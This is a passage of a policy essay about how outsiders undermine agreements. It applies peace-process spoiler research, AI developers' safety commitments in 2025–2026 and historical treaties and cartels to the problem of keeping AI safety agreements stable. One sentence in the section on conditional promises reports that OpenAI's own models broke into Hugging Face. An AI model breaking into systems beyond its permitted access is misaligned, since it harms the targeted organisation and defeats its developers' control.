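An outsider too weak to defeat the signatories may still be able to turn them against each other. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, explain this with a game-theoretic model. In the model, a government is negotiating with moderates from the opposing side, and extremists from that side want the talks to fail. The government wants the moderates to restrain the extremists but does not know whether they will try. It will carry out its part of the agreement only if it trusts the moderates enough.

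After an attack, the government has to decide whether the moderates could not prevent it or chose not to. It is more likely to conclude that they chose not to if they seem strong. An attack gives it less reason to change its mind about moderates who seem weak, because it would have expected some attacks anyway.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the government is 70% confident that the moderates are sincere and will continue only while its confidence is at least 50%. The extremists attempt one attack in each period. Insincere moderates, strong or weak, let 80% of attacks through. Sincere moderates let through 20% if they are strong and 70% if they are weak. The government then updates its confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

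| The moderates are | Confidence at the start | After an attack | After a period without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 37% | 90% |
| Weak | 70% | 67% | 78% |

A single attack ends the agreement if the moderates are strong, but if they are weak, it takes seven attacks in a row to bring the government's confidence below 50%. If the government starts out 90% confident in strong moderates, though, it is still 69% confident after one attack and 36% confident after a second.

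Kydd and Walter apply their model to Hamas, the Palestinian group that opposed the Oslo peace process between Israel and Yasser Arafat's Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Hamas carried out bombings around the signing of agreements in 1993 and 1994, but the process continued. Israelis did not expect Arafat to be able to stop every attack. In 1994, only 35% thought the PLO could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho.

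In January 1996 Arafat won 88% of the vote in the first Palestinian election, which made him look strong enough to act against Hamas. The next month Hamas began a new series of bombings. Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and in May voters replaced the Labor government with a more hard-line one under Benjamin Netanyahu.

But when Hamas launched ten attacks between July and October 1998, Netanyahu still signed a new agreement with Arafat at Wye. Israel would hand over territory only after the Palestinian Authority had met certain security requirements, and the CIA would check whether it had. Israelis therefore had a better way to judge Arafat's sincerity than counting attacks.

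The timing fits the model but does not prove what Hamas intended. Hamas may have attacked in 1996 to avenge Israel's killing of one of its bomb-makers. Kydd and Walter reply that Palestinian groups did not generally retaliate for Israeli actions, but the data they cite end in 1995 and combine Hamas with the PLO, so they are weak evidence about Hamas's attacks in 1996.

A later article by Kydd and Walter, *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), lists spoiling as one of five strategies behind terrorist violence. The other four are wearing down an enemy, intimidating a population, provoking an overreaction and outdoing a rival group. One bombing could serve several of these purposes, and an attack during peace talks is not always an attempt to end them.

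According to the 2006 article, spoilers try to make moderates look weak as well as untrustworthy. A government may care more about whether its partner can stop attacks than whether the partner is sincere. If it refuses to make concessions to a partner that cannot stop them, the weakness that protects an agreement in the example could instead destroy it.

### Signatories that keep the peace while others fight

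If outsiders could usually turn signatories against each other, signatories would return to war more often when an agreement leaves a party out. Nilsson (2008) tested this in *Partial Peace* with data on 82 peace agreements in 40 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She counted peace as broken if fighting between a government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year, starting with the year after the agreement.

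Nilsson measured peace among the signatories separately from peace in the whole conflict. In Colombia, for example, the government and the EPL, a rebel group, signed an agreement in 1991 and did not return to fighting at that level until 2004. The FARC and ELN, two groups that had not signed, kept fighting. Nilsson therefore counted 13 years of peace among the signatories but an immediate failure of peace overall.

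She found that leaving out one or more rebel groups had no statistically significant effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with each other, even when the excluded groups were fighting the government. But the risk of renewed fighting by anyone was 84% higher when an agreement left a group out. A group that had not signed was about twice as likely to fight as one that had.

Nilsson argues that signatories know which groups have not signed, expect them to keep fighting, and sign only if the agreement is worth having anyway, so later attacks do not surprise them. This fits Kydd and Walter's model, in which an attack does little harm if the government expected it. The two studies also concern somewhat different outsiders. Kydd and Walter's extremists belong to the same side as the moderates, who have promised to restrain them. Many of Nilsson's excluded rebels were separate groups that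 the signatories had never promised to control, so their attacks gave the government less reason to doubt the groups that had signed.

Her results do not show that outsiders are harmless to signatories. With only 82 agreements, she could have missed a real effect. The sample also leaves out any agreement that negotiators abandoned because they feared an outsider. Signatories can also stop carrying out an agreement without going back to war, as Israel did for a time under Netanyahu. The 84% increase is uncertain too, because it is not statistically significant when Nilsson controls for the number of warring parties differently.

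Including every group did not make the signatories more reliable either. If anything, they were more likely to fight each other after an all-inclusive agreement, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nilsson suggests that outside pressure may have led some of them to sign agreements they did not want, which would turn potential outside spoilers into inside ones.

According to American University (2016), Michael Findley and Joseph Young found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes during civil wars, and that attacks after a lull in violence often lead to renewed war. These findings may be compatible with Nilsson's, because a war can resume between the government and a group outside the agreement while the signatories remain at peace with each other.

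### Ending an agreement or changing its terms

Some parties that use violence after a peace agreement want better terms. *Who Spoils and Why*, a chapter of Reiter's *Fighting over Peace* (2016), distinguishes termination spoiling, which aims to end an agreement, from modification spoiling, which aims to change its terms or how the parties carry it out. In Reiter's data on peace agreements after the Cold War, the two are equally common. The spoilers include governments, armies, paramilitaries and rebel factions, some of them parties to the agreements and some not.

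RENAMO's conduct in Mozambique looks more like an attempt to change the peace agreement than to end it. RENAMO stalled on its commitments and threatened to boycott the elections and return to war. After the UN met some costly demands, it took part in the elections, accepted defeat and disarmed. Stedman recognised that an outsider may also use violence to force its way into negotiations. Reiter's finding suggests that custodians should consider such motives from the start rather than treat them as exceptions.

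A party that wants better terms has some reason to limit the damage it does, since it gains nothing if the agreement collapses. It can still misjudge how much the others will tolerate and destroy the agreement by accident. If the custodians overseeing an agreement satisfy one party with a concession, others may learn that violence wins concessions. But meeting one demand at a time can help show whether a party wants better terms or no agreement at all, and custodians of a safety agreement can treat a developer's objections the same way.

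### An analogy with AI developers

This research applies to AI developers only by analogy. None of the outsiders in the earlier examples is a spoiler under Stedman's definition, because they compete lawfully for customers and do not use violence. Many of them would also prefer a safety agreement to survive. Nilsson's percentages can't be used to estimate how often such agreements would fail. Her more reassuring finding may not apply either, because former enemies can keep the benefits of peace with each other while a third group fights on, but an outsider that takes a member's customers makes that member's restraint more expensive. Members can allow for this when they sign only if they can predict roughly how fast the outsider will grow.

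Kydd and Walter's argument may carry over better, because mistrust does not require violence. Suppose the members of a compute agreement have promised to keep outsiders off their chips, and an outsider releases a model that it seems to have trained in one member's data centres. The other members have to decide whether that member failed to notice or knowingly sold the access. The better its controls are, the harder it is to believe that it failed to notice. Even if the outsider only wanted a better model, it has damaged the members' trust in each other. Shared records and outside auditors could help an honest member prove that it had tried to keep its promise, much as the CIA's checks were supposed to do for the Palestinian Authority.

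Reiter's distinction suggests finding out which terms an outsider would accept before treating it as an enemy of the agreement. A small developer that lobbies against testing fees may stop if the members lower them. If its aims remain unclear, Greenhill and Major's approach would be to make joining more attractive and reduce what the developer could gain if the agreement failed. Members may also need help from the developer's home government. Stedman found that a state backing a spoiler can have valuable influence over it but may be slow to admit what it is doing. A government that sees a developer as a national champion could be just as reluctant.

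## How outside pressure has affected existing AI commitments

Competition from outsiders has weakened some AI safety commitments, mainly those that a single company made on its own. The EU's code of practice is backed by law, and one large developer's refusal to sign it has so far done no visible damage. The White House Accord requires so little that outsiders have hardly any reason to undermine it.

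Establishing why a company changed a commitment is harder than establishing that it did. Companies usually explain such changes, but a company can blame its competitors even when it wants to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons.

### Refusals to sign the EU's code

Two of the three chapters in the EU's code, on transparency and copyright, apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

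The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and Meta refused to sign it eight days later, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and said other parts would harm innovation.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI was still committed only to the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

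According to UGGC Avocats, a developer that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must show another way that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission has said it will check non-signatories more strictly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories have less paperwork and could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

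These differences matter more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could face is about $6 billion. The fine is for breaking the Act, so signatories can receive one too. If refusing to sign raised Meta's chance of the largest fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be about $60 million, or 0.03% of a year's revenue. Meta might accept that to keep more control over how it documents its models.

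The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives misleading answers can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

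Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them. In November the Commission also asked two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about their recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A case in which a signatory and a non-signatory committed similar breaches but received different penalties would be the clearest evidence of the consequences of refusing to sign.

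The refusals do not seem to have driven any major developer out of the code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, more than are on the September 2026 list, and the Commission gives no reason for the difference. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all signed at the start and are still on the list. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined a task force on applying the code six months after Meta's refusal. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a California law on frontier AI. There appears to be no public case of a signatory asking for weaker terms because Meta or xAI had refused.

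The EU postponed some of its AI rules in 2026. Those for high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the delay does not cover the duties in the code, which the Commission began to enforce on schedule, so it is poor evidence that the refusals weakened the code.

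This result fits the theory. Meta gains few customers by refusing to sign, because it has much the same duties under the Act as the signatories do, and complying does not slow them down much compared with Meta. Publishing its models' weights does not exempt Meta either, since Arab48 notes that the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

The code may influence even companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office now expects developers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta can choose its own method, but the office will probably compare the result with what signatories do.

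The code is still vulnerable if the Commission doesn't enforce it. If Meta could ignore the rules without consequences, signatories would have a much stronger reason to ask for relief. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use all of the Commission's powers, including removing models from the market. The letter also noted that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

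### Promises that depend on competitors

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, required certain safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide them. The original text required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

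Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to PC Gamer's summary, the company's explanation was that pausing is pointless while everyone else is "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

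The February change is the clearest case of competitors affecting a written safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Competition may not have been the only reason. A pause would also have reduced Anthropic's revenue and made it harder to raise money, and outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered. The promise was also less firm than it looked, because earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

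OpenAI made a similar exception in an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

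There seems to be no public record of OpenAI using this clause. The company promised to announce any adjustment, so it probably has not made one, though outsiders cannot rule out unannounced changes. The clause may also change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Competitors' conduct does not seem to have prompted the rewrite, which OpenAI announced after its own models had broken into Hugging Face and it had found that its next model might have critical hacking abilities.

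OpenAI's clause depends on whether another developer is careless, while Anthropic's condition depends on how close its competitors are, so different outsiders affect each one. The table assumes that Anthropic is well ahead of everyone except the outsider being considered.

| Outsider | OpenAI's safeguards | Anthropic's promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Close behind, with comparable safeguards | Stay as they are | No longer applies |
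| Close behind, releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May be loosened | No longer applies |
| Far behind, releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May be loosened | Still applies |

A single capable and careless outsider can therefore release both companies from part of what they promised. Anthropic's promise is especially fragile because even a careful competitor can suspend it. As long as OpenAI stays close to Anthropic, the promise has no effect, whatever other developers do.

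One developer's use of such a clause can also trigger another's. Suppose three developers each test dangerous models for 12 weeks, and all three have a clause like OpenAI's. An outsider releases a comparable model after two weeks of testing. The first developer cuts its own testing to six weeks, which is still more careful than the outsider. The second would have ignored the outsider because they don't compete, but it does compete with the first developer, so it cuts its testing to seven weeks. The third then cuts its testing to eight weeks. The outsider's release has led the three developers to cut a total of 15 weeks of testing without breaking their commitments.

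OpenAI's condition about overall risk gives less protection when several developers rely on it. Suppose the outsider's model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack each year, and each of the three developers would add half a percentage point by loosening its safeguards. Each could argue that its own addition was not meaningful, but together they would raise the chance to 11.5%. If the outsider has published its model's weights, the original 10% risk lasts as long as the model is useful, so the developers may never have a reason to tighten their safeguards again.

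Conditional promises have advantages too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer slows down because it expects its rival to do the same, and speeds up if the rival doesn't. An outsider that benefits from others' caution has a reason to be careful if it knows the others will respond to carelessness. But "may adjust" is too vague to be much of a threat, because an outsider can't tell what would trigger the response or how large it would be.

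The companies' conduct has also been more cautious than their promises. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed the main training of its next flagship model. OpenAI paused work after accidents. Pressure from competitors has therefore had a clearer effect on what these companies promise than on whether they pause. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time, so other developers have less reason to count on it.

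Amodei applies a similar condition to countries when he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If governments wrote this condition into an agreement, a disputed estimate of China's progress could release every member from its commitments at once. They could reduce this danger by specifying in the agreement what evidence counts and letting an independent body judge it.

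### The White House Accord and its signatories

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is 308 words long. According to Hindustan Times, it contains four commitments:

- Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems unintentionally.
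- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

The Accord has no penalties and no timetable (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a signatory can hire an auditor it likes and agree to tests that its models are likely to pass. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House didn't directly answer when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said that earlier voluntary commitments under President Biden had included specific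 guidelines for tests and reports, which the Accord lacks.

The signatories have taken some relevant steps since then. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors, Anthropic was bringing in evaluators, and Meta had updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models. Nvidia and xAI did not respond to questions. These steps are hard to credit to the Accord, because OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators two weeks before they signed it.

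Amazon and Microsoft sent Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella to the lunch where the companies agreed on the text, but neither company signed. The chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing. The table compares the Accord with the EU's code and with the public calls to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of four AI companies endorsed those calls within nine hours on 12 September.

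| Company | EU code | White House Accord | Leader backed pacing on 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign | No |
| Amazon | Signed | Did not sign | No |

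Microsoft and Amazon accepted the code, which the Commission can back with fines, but not the pledge, which has no penalties. Meta did the reverse. A company's refusal of one agreement is therefore a poor guide to its view of safety agreements in general.

The two signatories that had not backed pacing did much to shape the Accord. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had both publicly doubted that the industry needed to slow down. Stan, citing reports by Semafor and Politico, writes that Zuckerberg had the idea for the Accord after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. He discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. The final text contains nothing about speed. Basu (2026) described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating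 ambition*.

Zuckerberg may have written a mild accord to head off a stricter one, but it could also be mild because he wanted every company to sign it. The timing fits the first explanation, since he circulated the draft about two weeks after the calls to slow down. However, he described it as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and a text that everyone will sign can go no further than the least willing company accepts. For example, if Anthropic would accept a 30% slowdown, OpenAI 20% and Meta none, any agreement among the three would leave out the slowdown, whoever drafted it. The administration also opposed a slowdown and helped shape the text, according to Politico's sources, so the result might have been the same without Zuckerberg.

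Meta's position fits the theory less well than Nvidia's. Nvidia could lose sales if its chip customers did less research. Meta is a close follower with its own data centres, and under the theory it would gain customers if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic slowed down without it. A company that wanted only this advantage would have encouraged them to slow down. Zuckerberg may have expected that any slowdown would soon become compulsory for Meta too, or he may have thought it unnecessary, but his doubts alone don't show which.

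Both companies opposed a stricter agreement before it existed and signed one that suited them. Neither fits Stedman's description of an inside spoiler, which signs an agreement and then fails to carry it out. A company that holds out for weaker terms can limit an agreement more than an outsider who attacks it, because the other members need that company's consent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI could have agreed on stricter terms among themselves, but this would have left out Meta and increased their antitrust risk.

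Gan's model suggests that the Accord does not slow the race, so an outsider would gain little from its collapse. The Accord could become more important if the signatories write the promised industry standards and governments make them law. Companies that stayed out would then have a stronger reason to join, or to oppose the standards.

### The antitrust suit

The four subscribers who sued over the September calls filed on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in Northern California, on behalf of all the companies' paying US customers, according to Huamani. They say that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They also trace the coordination to the July statement by senior employees, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over ‘illegal agreement’*.

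None of the plaintiffs is an AI developer, and no public evidence suggests that a competitor paid for the case. Their complaint still resembles the five-firm example, in which members of an agreement offer less and customers are worse off. A developer outside the agreement can benefit from such a suit without doing anything, because the suit makes joint restraint riskier for that developer's competitors.

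The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and under American law similar conduct by competitors is not enough on its own. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Four executives who endorse the same essay on the same day may have coordinated or may have acted independently. But even a weak suit can deter companies from talking to each other, because a successful private plaintiff in an antitrust case can recover three times its losses.

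Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one before starting safety work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump rejected the case for a slowdown and called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". The companies therefore had no legal protection for a joint slowdown when the antitrust suit was filed.

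There is no public evidence that the suit has stopped a planned agreement. Anthropic may have decided to delay training unilaterally out of caution about antitrust law, since the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but it could also have had other reasons. If the suit does push companies to decide separately, restraint will be less stable, because none of them can rely on a promise from the others.

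The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, the Los Angeles Times reports. A company could face a lawsuit for agreeing with others to slow down and an investigation for releasing something dangerous. A law requiring the same precautions from all companies would reduce both problems, since companies would not have to agree on the precautions among themselves.

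China's official reaction shows how an excluded party may see such an agreement. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Chinese state media also presented it as a response to Chinese competition. Amodei had made this criticism easier by writing openly about the American lead. It would be easier to tell whether the complaint is sincere or merely convenient if the companies offered Chinese developers terms for joining.

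### Lobbying against binding rules

Investors and developers have also tried to prevent binding rules from passing. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It started with commitments of more than $100 million. Meta set up its own political committees and promised them tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

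Brockman also signed the White House Accord for OpenAI. His political donations are personal, and Altman has said that OpenAI welcomes consistent federal safety requirements, so the donations don't prove that the company opposes binding rules. But they show that a company's signature on a voluntary pledge is weak evidence of which laws its leaders would support.

Start-up investors welcomed the government's hands-off approach at events that Andreessen Horowitz organised in San Francisco in October, according to the Los Angeles Times. The firm's head advises Trump on science and technology, so the firm can influence policy without spending money on elections. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules could hold back the industry.

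The best evidence that lobbying changed a rule is the cut from 90 days to 30 in the executive order on testing. Some of Trump's advisers also wanted the cut, so it is unclear how much the companies' lobbying mattered. The evidence that lobbying caused the wider absence of federal rules is weaker, because Trump says that regulation would help China and "kill the Golden Goose", and he might have opposed it without any lobbying.

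Companies and investors give two main reasons for opposing binding rules: the rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones continued, and incumbents would use them to keep out competitors. David Sacks combined these arguments in September. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", as Berkowitz reported. Anthropic's later delay met part of that challenge. It did not settle whether Anthropic would also benefit from rules that bound its competitors, which is quite possible even if the company believes its own warnings.

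Some people who have worked on safety at the companies doubt that voluntary measures are enough. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that model generations were now only weeks apart. Legislatures move much more slowly, so opponents of binding rules can often succeed by delaying them.

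The industry's political spending did not produce a clear victory. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and surveys suggest that voters' worries about AI and data centres contributed, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This doesn't show that the spending failed, because the industry's candidates might have done worse without it. The EU has since renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a politically weaker Trump will make one easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees cooperation with Congress as a way to open talks, though a slow one.

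## How treaties and cartels have dealt with outsiders

Treaties on ozone, tuna, warships and nuclear weapons all left capable states outside, and so did the oil cartel OPEC. Their members tried import bans, payments, export controls and putting up with the outsiders, with very different results.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. China and India were the most important countries to stay out at first. They used little of these chemicals per person but expected to equip hundreds of millions of homes with refrigerators, and CFCs were cheap. Outside the treaty, they could keep using CFCs and still benefit from the ozone layer that other countries paid to protect.

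Members of the Montreal Protocol responded first with trade bans. From 1990 they stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they also stopped selling CFCs to them and refused their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The bans mattered most to countries that depended on exports. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992.

Taiwan could not join the treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but the treaty exempted non-members from its trade bans if they followed its rules. A note from the Global Atmosphere Division explains that, for the chemicals added in 1990, a country that had not ratified the addition could avoid the ban by showing before the end of March 1993 that it fully complied. Taiwan cut its use of CFCs to avoid the bans. Such an exemption lets an outsider that cannot join avoid the penalty, so it has no reason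 to turn against the agreement as the barred firm did in the five-firm example.

The bans put less pressure on China and India, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. Both held out for money and technology. In London in 1990, members created a Multilateral Fund to pay for the switch to safer chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also received technology from richer members and a grace period, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. By mid-1991 the treaty had 71 members, and 13 developing countries had joined since the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

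Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the Montreal Protocol's fund "pivotal" in persuading developing countries to ratify. In its first years, the fund allocated $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries. China received the most, and India came second with about $40 million. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also attributes the treaty's success to the bargain over money and technology but, as the title indicates, does not expect the same approach to carry over to other agreements. The bargain cost little partly because chemical companies had already found substitutes for many uses.

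World consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does, fell from about 1,159,000 tonnes in 1986 to 282,000 in 1995. Rich countries made almost all of that cut, since developing members did not have to limit their use of CFCs until 1999. The fall therefore shows that outsiders did not undo the members' cuts, but it is little evidence of what the fund achieved.

CFC smuggling grew as rich countries closed their markets. Common estimates for the mid-1990s are around 20,000 tonnes a year, or 7% of the consumption that remained in 1995. Much of it came from Russia, China and India, which were members of the treaty by then, so a ban on trade with outsiders could not stop it. Smugglers also passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which look the same and, according to the Global Atmosphere Division's note, did not count towards a country's consumption.

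### Tuna ships under new flags

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its member countries. A fishing ship has to follow the rules of the country where its owner registers it. In the 1980s and 1990s, owners who wanted to escape the limits registered their ships in Panama, Honduras or Belize, which were not members. These owners benefited from the members' restraint, which left more fish in the sea and kept the price high.

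ICCAT's members could not monitor the whole Atlantic, but they could track the bluefin tuna trade because most of the valuable fish went to Japan, which was a member. From 1993 ICCAT required each shipment of frozen bluefin to carry a document stating where the fish came from and which country's flag the ship flew. ICCAT could compare these documents with the catches countries reported to identify the countries whose ships were ignoring the limits.

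In 1996 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize and Honduras immediately and from Panama a little later. Panama joined ICCAT in 1998 and removed offending ships from its register, and ICCAT lifted the ban on Panamanian bluefin the following year. Honduras joined in 2001 and Belize in 2005.

Many of the ships moved to other flags, such as Cambodia's and Bolivia's. ICCAT banned imports from some of those countries too, but an owner could change flags faster than the commission could agree on a ban. From 2002 it therefore kept lists of individual ships, so that a ship stayed listed when it changed flags. Japan and Taiwan also arranged to scrap dozens of the ships or bring them back under regulation.

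Outsiders were only part of the problem. For 2007, ICCAT's scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes of bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, but the members allowed themselves 29,500. The scientists later estimated that the actual catch was around 61,000 tonnes.

### OPEC and the producers outside it

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, had no comparable power over outside producers. After oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s, Britain, Norway and Mexico, which needed OPEC only to keep prices high, developed new fields and sold all the oil they could pump.

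| Crude oil output, million barrels a day | 1979 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| OPEC | 31 | 16 |
| All other producers | 32 | 38 |
| World | 63 | 54 |

OPEC lost 15 million barrels a day, 6 million to outsiders and 9 million to falling demand. High prices had led customers to save oil or switch to other fuels. OPEC's members made things worse for each other by exceeding their quotas, and Saudi Arabia absorbed most of the loss. Its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to around 2.5 million by the summer of 1985, roughly the same as Britain's.

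That autumn Saudi Arabia stopped defending the price and began to win back customers. The price of oil fell from about $27 a barrel in 1985 to an average of about $14 in 1986. Saudi output rose to 4.9 million barrels a day, which earned the country about $68 million a day, the same as at its low point the summer before. Britain's output barely changed, and its daily oil revenue fell from about $68 million to $35 million.

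As in the five-firm example, the outsider lost far more than the members did when the restraint ended. From 1987 Norway held its output below plan to help OPEC support the price, still without joining, as a far-sighted free rider might have done earlier. Before the collapse, each outsider had reason to leave such limits to others, because its own output was too small to determine whether Saudi Arabia would end its restraint.

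### Germany and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It also capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Germany did not sign it. The Treaty of Versailles already restricted Germany's navy more harshly, but let it replace its old battleships with new ones of up to 10,000 tons.

In the late 1920s the German navy designed a ship that exploited the difference between the two treaties. The *Deutschland* officially kept to 10,000 tons but carried six 11-inch guns. It could outgun any cruiser the Washington members were allowed to build and outrun nearly all their battleships. Its value depended partly on the treaty limits they had accepted, since they could otherwise have built larger cruisers to match it.

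Germany reportedly offered to give up its Deutschland-class warships if the members of the Washington Treaty admitted Germany with an allowance of 125,000 tons of capital ships, about 24% of Britain's. Britain and the United States were inclined to make concessions, but France refused because admission would have undone the naval limits of Versailles. Germany completed three of the ships, and France began two fast battleships designed to hunt them.

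In 1935 Britain agreed on its own to a German fleet of 35% of British tonnage. Hitler, by then in power, renounced the agreement four years later. No one can know whether Germany would have kept to the smaller figure, since a later government might have broken those terms too. The offer was also a way to escape Versailles. But refusing it did not preserve the limits France cared about, and the later deal conceded more to Germany.

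Germany was an outsider that wanted better terms, like the parties Reiter describes that use violence to change a peace agreement. An AI developer could similarly seek better terms by announcing a powerful open-weight model and offering to withhold it in return for lighter audits or a say in the rules. Members would have to consider whether other outsiders would then prepare models only to win concessions for withholding them.

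### India and the nuclear suppliers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets only states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep such weapons. Other members must renounce them and accept inspections, and in return may share in civilian nuclear technology. India refused to sign a treaty that gave China a permanent right to nuclear weapons but denied India the same right.

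In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to carry out the inspections that the NPT would have required.

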